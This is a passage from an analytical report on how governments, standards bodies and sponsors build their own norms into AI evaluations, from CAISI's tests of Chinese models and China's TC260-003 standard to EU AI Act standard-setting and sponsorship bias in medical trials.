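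One part of the evaluation measured how far the models agreed with the Chinese Communist Party. CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. That December, CAISI used an expanded set on another model and defined the score as the average percentage of Party talking points that an answer aligns with. Suppose three questions have four talking points each, and a model's answers align with one, none and two of them. Its score is the average of 25, 0 and 50 per cent, or 25 per cent.

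NIST announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Party narratives as the American models. That ratio doesn't show how often a model agreed with the Party. On the expanded set, CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested, agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese.

It matters who wrote the talking points, because they serve as the answer key. NIST's announcement credits its private benchmarks to CAISI, academic institutions and other federal agencies, but doesn't identify who built which. Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) describes a July 2025 government memo showing that the State and Commerce Departments put a standard set of questions to Chinese models in both languages, to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's line. The two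 tests are similar enough to suggest a common origin, but not to prove one. If diplomats wrote the talking points, their view of what counts as misleading became part of the score. That could affect a question about a disputed reef, though it would hardly affect one about whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989.

The score also treats censorship as the repetition of talking points. By CAISI's definition, a model that refuses to discuss the 1989 killings agrees with the Party no more than a frank model does, because it repeats none. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested for this kind of avoidance by giving 19 models 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as that Taiwan is in fact independent. DeepSeek V4 Flash went along with only 18 per cent of these, compared with 96 per cent of harmless claims on other subjects. Claude Opus 5 went along with 83 per cent of the critical claims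 and 70 per cent of the harmless ones. A test that counts only talking points could miss most of DeepSeek V4 Flash's censorship.

### Criticism and defence of the evaluation

The sharpest critic was Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with the usual refusals removed and so has an interest in how governments treat open models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he calls the evaluation "a political hit piece". He objects that CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody else can rerun, left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, and never tested American models for American bias.

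His complaint about open models is only partly fair, because gpt-oss is an open-weight model and CAISI found that it resisted hijacking at least as well as DeepSeek's models did. His complaint about American bias is stronger, since a test that contains only Beijing's talking points can't show whether a model repeats Washington's. The omission was avoidable, because researchers can write matching items. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), for example, paired the Tiananmen killings with the Kent State shootings.

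The best defence of CAISI is that others found much the same thing. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai showing that DeepSeek's May 2025 model was its most tightly controlled so far and often answered political questions with standard government phrasing. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency reports in *Guided Intelligence* that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance. The Swedish agency is also a state body with a mandate to look for foreign influence, so its findings support CAISI less than SpeechMap's do.

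*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the size of the effect depends on the setup. Its authors asked several models 100 questions on ten subjects sensitive in China and measured how far each model's answers differed from those of the comparison group. DeepSeek-R1 stood out on every subject, but the same model hosted by Amazon did not. Most of the comparison models were Western, and the authors acknowledge that Asian ones might have changed the result.

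The finding that DeepSeek's models repeat Party positions therefore looks sound. The built-in norm is the decision to look for one government's talking points and count them as a risk to American national security. NIST is open about the mandate behind that decision. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's current name, the centre's tasks include assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems, but not domestic influence from American ones.

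### CAISI's later evaluations

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025. In Chinese, the model agreed with Party talking points about as often as R1-0528 did, but in English it agreed with only 7 per cent of them. CAISI warned against comparing these figures with its September figures for DeepSeek, because it had added questions and talking points in between. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 covered only capability and cost, and its July assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also covered security and safeguards. Neither reported a score for Party narratives.

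Even tests of pure capability need weights. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

CAISI gave equal weight to five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. With those weights, a plain average of the published percentages is 83 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 63 per cent for V4 Pro. A university that cared only about science and mathematics would get 93 and 89 from the same results. Equal weighting is not specifically American, but a ministry of education would have had reason to choose different weights.

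CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, a precaution that many benchmark makers don't take. DeepSeek had reported its own selection of tests, on which V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. It also helped that CAISI included tests that DeepSeek's engineers couldn't have seen, although Hartford objects to keeping tests private.

The 2026 evaluations contain results that don't suit a government promoting American AI. V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran the mathematics tests with an instruction that Z.ai recommended. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. These are good signs that CAISI wasn't skewing scores towards American companies.

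One decision in the GLM-5.2 assessment does work against Chinese models. For the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, including any filters their developers add. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters their developers use in their own services, and it acknowledges that testing those services might give different results. Since anyone can download the Chinese models and run them without filters, this is a reasonable way to measure what a malicious user could do, but a business that buys access directly from Z.ai would need a test of Z.ai's own service.

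### What NIST asked of its partners

NIST also influences tests that it doesn't run. In 2024 it set up a consortium on measuring AI safety that grew to about 280 companies, universities and other groups. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent them a revised research agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from members, and it asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". In the earlier agreement, NIST had encouraged research on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth. NIST also cut the agreement's work on tracing the origin of digital content.

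Both versions call for researchers to reduce bias, but the meaning of "bias" differs. A lender's chatbot that offers women worse terms would be an obvious subject for a test under the old wording, whereas a researcher following the new one might first check whether the chatbot lectures its users about gender. The agreement set no scoring rule, so its influence came through members' own judgments of what NIST would now welcome. Wired's report doesn't show how many changed their research.

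NIST changed the consortium again in 2026, removing "safety" from its name and asking existing members to sign an amendment, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that the consortium's aims now include encouraging the use of American AI. One of its six groups still has "bias" in its title. That group works with a research agency of the US intelligence services to make language models more useful to intelligence analysts, by working on problems such as misinformation and flawed reasoning.

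### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", means not skewing answers towards dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of one. If an agency ends a contract because a model breaks these principles, the supplier has to pay for the model's removal.

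The order presents both principles as matters of accuracy, but its examples are of different kinds. One is a model's images of the Pope and the American founders with the wrong race or sex, which anyone can check against the historical record. Another is a model's answer that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Most people would find that answer absurd, but it is a moral judgement that no record could disprove. A tester who marked both as failures of truth-seeking would be treating a value judgement as a fact in the second case.

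A neutral standard would also have to apply to every ideology. The order's definition of neutrality covers partisan judgements in general, but the order names only one ideology as a danger. An agency that built its test questions from the order's examples would look hard for left-wing bias and might miss right-wing bias.

The White House budget office followed with guidance in December 2025. It asked agencies to collect documents from suppliers, such as the rules for using a model and a description of how it works, and to give users a way to report biased answers. It set no official benchmark or pass mark, which avoids putting a single political test into law but leaves suppliers to guess what evidence of neutrality will satisfy an agency. CAISI may help decide, since NIST has announced an agreement for CAISI to support the evaluation of AI in federal procurement.

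### The British change of remit

When ministers launched Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, they promised that it would explore every risk, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

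The institute's published work has largely followed the new remit. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 deals mainly with hacking, biology and chemistry, models' ability to act on their own, and how well safeguards resist attack, but it also covers social questions such as political persuasion and people's emotional dependence on chatbots. In a study with academic partners, the institute tested how far 19 models could shift the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Social harms can apparently stay on the programme if officials can also see them as threats to security.

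Here the norm affects the choice of what to test, and it needn't affect any score. The institute can measure a model's hacking ability accurately without anyone there testing whether the model gives worse advice to people with foreign names. Other British bodies, such as the equality and data protection regulators, can still look into discrimination, so it's fair to argue that a small technical institute should be able to specialise. But the institute often receives models before their release, and those regulators usually don't.

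Readers can learn of the change from a minister's announcement, and can compare what the institute published before and after. The change is harder to notice from a single report, since someone reading about a hacking test has no reason to think about bias.

### China's test for core socialist values

China writes its political norm into the test. The Washington Times (2025) describes a 2023 directive that requires Chinese developers to teach their models to stick to "core socialist values". Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must undergo a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The national cybersecurity standards committee set out what the assessment involves in TC260-003, issued in February 2024. GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, made this approach a national standard. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but a company that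 ignored it would have trouble showing the regulator that its service is safe.

TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first is content that violates core socialist values, and the others are discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. A company builds three question banks and draws a sample from each. The table gives the minimum sizes and pass marks, with the number of answers each mark implies for the smallest permitted sample.

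| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions in the sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable (900 answers) |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused (285 answers) |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused (15 answers) |

Under the last row, a chatbot that refused everything would fail, which corrects a fault in AILuminate. The questions a model should answer must also include some on China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes, so a company can't stay out of trouble by having its chatbot avoid politics. The chatbot has to discuss the political system, and its answers must also pass the content test.

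The "core socialist values" group has eight risks, which include undermining state power and damaging the country's image, but also promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. Most governments would accept some of these as harms. Because the standard pools them, readers can't tell from a 90 per cent pass whether a model failed on extremism or on criticism of the government.

The 90 per cent pass mark also leaves room for many failures on core socialist values. Each of the eight risks needs at least 50 questions, so together they may account for only 400 of the 2,000 in the bank, or 20 per cent. In a sample of 1,000 with the same proportions, 200 questions would concern core socialist values. A chatbot could fail half of them, answer everything else acceptably and still pass. The refusal tests limit this, and so does direct testing by the authorities. In July 2024 the Financial Times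 reported that officials were putting their own questions to companies' models.

CAISI, an American state body, chose both the subject and the questions for its test of DeepSeek. In China, the state sets the categories and the pass marks, but companies write most of the questions and judge the answers, or hire someone to do so. A company that is unsure whether a question is acceptable has good reason to treat it as unacceptable, so its test may be stricter than the standard requires.

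### Announced norms and neutral labels

The three governments can be compared on the same points.

| Case | Norm | Where it sits in the test | How readers learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek | Agreement with Beijing is a security risk | Choice of questions and talking points | Mandate is public; the result appears as inaccuracy |
| US order on "woke AI" | DEI is an ideology that distorts answers | Conditions for buying a model | Named in the order, under the heading of truth and neutrality |
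| UK institute | Security comes before bias and free speech | Choice of subjects | Announced once; absent from individual results |
| Chinese standard | Answers must respect core socialist values | Risk list, question banks and pass marks | Named in the standard, under the heading of security |

Of the three governments, China's is the most explicit about its norm. A foreign researcher can read the standard, count the questions and disagree with it. But someone in Brazil who asks a Chinese model about Xinjiang gets what looks like an ordinary answer, with no sign that a rule about socialist values helped to form it. All three governments also use the word "security", which can refer to a stolen password, a biological weapon or an embarrassing fact about a ruling party.

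The American case is harder to classify because the norm and the measurement overlap. "Inaccurate and misleading" is a claim about facts, and many of the Party's claims about Xinjiang or Tiananmen are false, which anyone can say without being loyal to the United States. But it is a political choice to look for the Party's false claims and not other governments', and a reader who sees only the final score has no reason to think about that choice.

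### Whether governments may choose the priorities

There is a good argument that an elected government has more right than a company or a foundation to choose what tests cover. No institute can test for everything, so somebody has to decide what comes first. Voters can remove a government whose priorities they dislike, and legislators can question its officials, but outsiders can't vote on the priorities of OpenAI or Coefficient Giving. Governments also know things about weapons programmes and foreign spies that other sponsors don't. On this view, it was proper for British ministers to put biological weapons ahead of bias, and for American officials to ask for tests on Chinese propaganda.

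The argument applies to the choice of questions but not to the answers, because winning an election gives a government no special knowledge of how often DeepSeek's models repeat a talking point. The argument also works less well for people abroad. A software company in Kenya may use CAISI's results to choose a model, but it has no vote in the United States and may not share the US government's view of which foreign influence is malign.

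The main objection is that readers tend to treat NIST's figures as they would a measurement of length, because NIST is best known for measurement. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a congressman who hoped that the evaluation would win votes for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices. Lutnick spoke of "adversary AI" in the announcement, and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the phrase to the report. When an announcement combines a minister's comments with a laboratory's figures, readers can't easily separate the figures from the minister's interpretation of them.

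NIST stated in the same announcement that the evaluation responded to the president's plan, so anyone who read the whole page knew who had asked for it and why. This is a fair defence against a charge of deception, but the people most likely to be misled are those who see "four times as many" only in a headline or a sales presentation.

The democratic argument also depends on the public being able to see what the government has chosen. An executive order of June 2026 directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. The three agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the head of the NSA decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White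 House was reining in CAISI. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, cites reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings, and asks two White House officials to let it continue where possible. CAISI still published its GLM-5.2 assessment that July.

A government has good reason to keep some hacking tests secret, since publishing the tasks could help attackers. But the threshold is a judgement about how much danger is acceptable, and voters can't hold the government to account for a threshold they aren't allowed to see.

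## Whose norms do standards bodies write down?

Governments often leave the details of a law to standards bodies, most of which are private organisations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires risk management, suitable data, accuracy and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or assess credit, but it rarely defines how much of each is enough. The people who write the standards fill in much of that detail. They work under a mandate from the EU, but their employers usually pay for their time.

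### How a standard acquires legal force

The EU has worked this way since 1985, when it began to limit product laws to "essential requirements". The Commission, the EU's executive, asks a recognised standards body to write a standard that supports a particular law. It then assesses the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities assume that a product that follows this "harmonised standard" meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show in another way that its product meets those requirements.

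The presumption is especially valuable under the AI Act because most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, calls this an important win for industry.

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The European Commission argues that this interest doesn't extend to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because a standard has no legal effect until the EU's Official Journal publishes its reference. Outsiders can comment on a complete draft during a public enquiry, but by then the experts have settled most of the wording.

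Drafting has been slow. The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards in May 2023. In February 2025 its officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. A year later, the Commission still hadn't cited any of the standards. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the delay was one reason legislators postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and medical devices. Those dates are fixed, so companies must comply even if the remaining standards arrive late.

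Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the first citation on 19 October 2026. The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which deals with the same subject. A company that follows the standard must still show that it meets the Act's other requirements, such as those on training data.

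### Who drafts the standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* gives the committee's formal scope as supporting EU "legislation, policies, principles, and values", so the committee has an open mandate to write norms down.

Experts usually join through a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN, and pay it a membership fee. They or their employers also cover travel and working time. Small working groups draft the text by consensus, meaning that no important party keeps up a serious objection. National bodies then vote on the finished draft. Both stages favor people who can attend for years. A company with offices in several countries can also join several national bodies. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about seven people from different countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have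 the same line manager.

Four organisations represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. They can take part but can't vote. The EU pays them a total of about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover their work on standards of every kind.

Companies can also gain influence before any debate starts. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it as the starting point for the draft, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change.

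### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, and even the Commission doesn't know who employs them. The experts' online platform shows only which national body appointed each of them. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others from posts and conference profiles. By January 2025 it had found 143 people. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 represented universities or think tanks and 13 represented civil society, which leaves 29 others.

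The list is incomplete, since the Commission spoke of more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, the search missed 57, and the share from corporations and consultancies would be 39 per cent if none of the missing people belonged to either group and 67.5 per cent if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect bias in who lists their membership online. But consultants look for clients on LinkedIn and civil servants mostly don't, so 55 per cent may be too high.

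The committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the European Commission, it showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both this and the campaigners' figure could be right if consultants called themselves independents in the questionnaire. In the campaigners' sample, 89 of the 143 people (62 per cent), including consultants, didn't represent a corporation. The two counts may therefore differ mainly over whom consultants represent, and consultants don't have to name their clients.

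The count gives little support to the campaigners' more specific claim that the largest technology companies dominate. About 13 of the 54 corporate representatives worked for American companies, the same number as came from civil society. The evidence for dominance comes instead from interviews about who does the work. An officer of one national committee said about 20 people there kept track of AI standards and at most five wrote them. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Microsoft also hosted one of the committee's plenary meetings in its Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin. A head of delegation has to present the position the national body agreed, but can influence how that body reaches it.

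### The case for company experts

The European Commission defends the companies' role, arguing that turning law into technical specifications requires industry expertise and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It also rejects extending the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standards bodies. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict, which would exclude anyone whose employer sells AI systems.

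This is a good argument against excluding companies, but not against naming participants' employers. The Commission says only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

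People from outside large companies hold some important posts. Small Business Standards, one of the four funded organisations, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights.

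In October 2026 the Commission proposed requiring standards bodies to ensure that civil society, academia and small firms can take part, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The proposal would also cut the average drafting time from six years to four. Faster drafting could undo some of the benefit of wider participation, because newcomers need time to learn the procedures, while companies often bring text they have already written. One nonprofit's expert said it had taken nine months just to get access to JTC 21's documents.

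### A dispute over the meaning of risk

A clause that changed under pressure would be better evidence of whose norms ended up in a standard than membership figures, which can't show this. The closest documented case concerns the word "risk".

SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. European committees are supposed to give priority to international standards that meet European legal needs. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and its European counterpart, JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use 42001 as its quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for the corresponding European text.

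The objection was that ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act addresses risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 200 qualified women a year. The company expects their complaints to cost €50,000, and fixing the tool would cost €80,000. A company that considers only its own risk could reasonably leave the tool alone. If it must also count the harm to the women, the repair may be justified even though the company loses money on it.

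The dispute delayed work on the quality management standard by more than a year. The experts eventually agreed to go through 42001 line by line, keep what fitted European law and depart from the rest. The Commission also ruled 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, partly because of its concept of risk, and presumably wouldn't have accepted the same concept in the standard that replaced it. That standard, EN 18286, is a separate European text, which the Commission cited in October 2026.

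Companies with many seats and a head start on the drafting failed to get the text they wanted, which counts against the view that industry controls the outcome. The account of their lobbying comes from one anonymous participant, but the committee's chair and the Commission confirm that 42001 didn't fit the Act. The Commission could insist on its own norm because the norm was already in the law and the Commission could refuse to cite the standard. The Commission has less to insist on where the law is vaguer. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones.

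The same participant said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition until the European law exposed the problem. The companies all shared this norm, and it became visible only when a sponsor with a different idea of risk asked for a standard.

States can use the international route too. In November 2026, China's market regulator held a press conference about an international standard on AI data quality, drafted under Chinese leadership. The Bulgarian newspaper report *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект* (24 Chasa) relays the announcement that the EU had adopted the standard and that it would help assess compliance with European requirements. But adoption by a European standards body wouldn't by itself create a presumption of conformity, which also requires a reference in the Official Journal.

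### Turning a right into a procedure

Article 9 of the AI Act requires companies to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but the Act gives no figure. Legislators left the details to standards, and the Commission gave JTC 21 the task of writing them. Standards writers usually prescribe a process rather than a result. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair at the time, said this makes it harder to enforce an outcome. If the standard only requires a company to set a limit, record it and check the system against it, the company that sells the system chooses the limit. In most cases the same company will also judge whether the system meets it.

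Bias raises the same problem. Shrishak explained that a standard may list steps for finding and addressing bias in a dataset, and a company can complete them all without removing the harm. Suppose a recruitment tool shortlists 50 per cent of qualified men and 42 per cent of equally qualified women, so the women's rate is 84 per cent of the men's. A company that requires at least 80 per cent would approve the tool, while one that requires 90 per cent would have to fix it, even if both followed the same steps and kept equally good records. If the first company used the tool, it would shortlist 80 fewer of every 1,000 qualified women who applied than it would at the men's rate.

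AILuminate's makers at least published a number for each grade, which outsiders can dispute. People drafting a European standard would find it harder to set such numbers. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it must also avoid interpreting the law. Setting a maximum level of bias would be difficult without interpreting the law, and omitting one lets the company choose its own.

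There is still a good case for procedures over fixed limits, because no single limit would suit both a toy and a tool that diagnoses cancer, and a limit written today might soon look too lax or too strict. Member states and the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard they consider inadequate. But a procedure that lets companies set their own limits protects people only if someone else can see and challenge those limits.

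### Rules for the evaluators themselves

AEF-1 came from a network of evaluators, but other organisations have also begun to write rules for evaluators, including the companies that outsiders assess. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published an account of its members' approaches to third-party assessment and how such assessments should work. In 2026 government institutes from nine countries and the EU published guidance for evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. NIST, the American standards agency, had meanwhile invited comments on its *Outline* (2025) for a general standard on AI testing.

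| Document | Scope | Independence | Reporting and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Outside checks on claims about severe risks | Values independent judgement, but allows some assessments by separate internal teams | Comprehensive reporting, under confidentiality agreements; no right to publish |
| International network | Running existing automated tests, mostly of capability | No section on it | Reports should refer to the purpose of the test; no section on publication |
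| NIST outline | A general framework for testing AI systems | One line on ensuring assessors' independence | Reports should explain evaluators' choices and priorities |

The Forum says developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". In practice, the developer chooses those times and depths. SecureBio, for instance, got four days with GPT-6 Astra. The Forum also recommends giving assessors only "the minimum information necessary", which is a sensible precaution against leaks of model weights or dangerous methods. But if the developer decides what is necessary, an assessor may never learn that the developer withheld something relevant.

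The Forum presents all this as a description of current practice, not as a standard. It also supports assessments in which outsiders choose their own methods, and it wants reviewers independent enough to challenge a developer's assumptions. These are real concessions from the side being assessed. But its definition of open-ended assessment also includes reviews by people who work for the developer, if they are "sufficiently independent" of the teams that ran the original tests. Such reviews may still be useful.

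The international network's guidance openly encourages evaluators to include the client's norms in the test. It advises them to consider business objectives, particularly when they work for private firms. In its example, an employer may want to judge a hiring tool by recall (the share of strong candidates it finds) or by precision (the share of its chosen candidates who are strong).

| Setting | Shortlisted | Strong candidates shortlisted | Recall | Precision | Strong candidates missed |
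|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 300 | 90 | 90% | 30% | 10 |
| Strict | 60 | 54 | 54% | 90% | 46 |

An employer with little time for interviews may prefer the strict setting, although 46 strong candidates then miss out. The network is right that a test should fit its purpose, and asking evaluators to state that purpose helps readers see whose interests it serves. But the applicants also have an interest in the result, and nobody asks them which error is worse. The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results, so it doesn't help an evaluator decide what score is good enough.

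NIST's outline does more than the other two documents to make value judgements explicit. Evaluators would have to explain why they put one objective ahead of another and what they could not measure. The outline's list of concerns that an organisation would typically need to address includes security, physical safety, misuse, privacy and performance, but not discrimination. The list is illustrative, but the omission matches NIST's decision earlier that year to drop "AI fairness" from its agreement with outside researchers.

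NIST plans to give its draft to INCITS/AI, a private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If SC 42 takes it up, NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor. SC 42 could then drop the duty to explain evaluators' choices during negotiations, in which companies can help write the rules for tests of their own products.

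## How can a sponsor's norm be detected?

If evaluators don't have to explain their choices, outsiders have to infer a sponsor's norm from the tests and their results. Medical researchers have the most practice at this. Since the mid-1990s they have compared trials funded by drug companies with trials that had other funding.

### What medicine has measured

The main summary is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and four colleagues published in 2017. They collected 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies, and pooled the figures. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the table, a risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100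 sponsored ones did.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
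| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

The reviewers rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The interval for harms is too wide to show anything.

The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, how many patients they lost track of and whether they reported outcomes selectively. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. So a reader who checked each study against the standard checklist would not have found the difference. This is probably because the checklist covers how researchers ran a trial but not much about why they designed it that way. A company can run a trial faultlessly but compare its drug with a weak competitor, or measure only the outcome on which the drug does well.

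Cochrane attributes the gap to sponsorship, but part of it may arise because companies mainly fund trials of drugs they already expect to work. That explains the difference in conclusions less well, because conclusions matched the study's own results less often in sponsored studies. One of the reviewers, Professor Bero, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

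A later study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, covered 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92 per cent) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80 per cent).

Medical researchers can make such comparisons because most trial reports declare their funding and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. AI benchmarks differ much more from one another, and their makers don't always disclose who paid. Medical researchers also look for results that favour the sponsor's product. That method couldn't pick up the norms of a foundation that has no product, so an investigator has to examine the test itself to find them.

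### Tracing the list of harms

An investigator can start by looking in the sponsor's policies for the source of each category in a hazard taxonomy. The next step is to compare the taxonomy with a list of risks from another source and note which risks it omits.

DICES, a collection of people's safety judgements about chatbot conversations, is a good place to look for a sponsor's norm. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*), most of whom worked at Google, asked raters up to 24 questions about each conversation. Many of the questions concern dangers that almost any list would include, such as content that could cause serious injury or incite hatred. Others cover "policy violations", such as promoting brands, celebrities or products. A "yes" to any question marks the whole conversation as unsafe, so promoting a brand counts as much as giving advice that could kill someone. The categories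 extend those in an earlier paper on LaMDA, the Google chatbot that also supplied the conversations. A company has good reason not to want its chatbot to endorse products, but a consumer group might not have called that a matter of safety.

A match between a taxonomy and a policy doesn't show which influenced the other, and both may have borrowed from a third document. Comparing their dates helps to settle this. Other companies' policies help too, since a category that the taxonomy shares only with the sponsor's policy is better evidence than one that everybody uses. The independent list also has authors with their own values, and comparing the two lists won't reveal a harm that is missing from both. The investigator has to read the grading rules as well as the headings, because a list of AILuminate's categories, for example, wouldn't show its requirement for disclaimers.

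### Reweighting the scores

When a test maker publishes a score for each category, anyone can recalculate the total with other weights and find the weights at which two models swap ranks. For example, HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests, of which 100 concern copyright and 56 concern chemical and biological dangers, according to *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026). A plain average therefore gives copyright nearly twice as much weight, which might suit a record company but probably not a health ministry.

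If one model beats another in every category, no set of weights can reverse their order, so the investigator doesn't need to test the weights further. If each model wins some categories, the investigator can calculate how far the weights would have to change to reverse the order. A sponsor whose model leads only within a narrow range of weights that includes the official ones needs to justify those weights.

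Reweighting can't account for a harm the test has no questions about, because there is no score to reweight. It also shows only how much the result depends on the weights, so finding out who chose them and why takes other evidence.

### Asking other people to judge the same items

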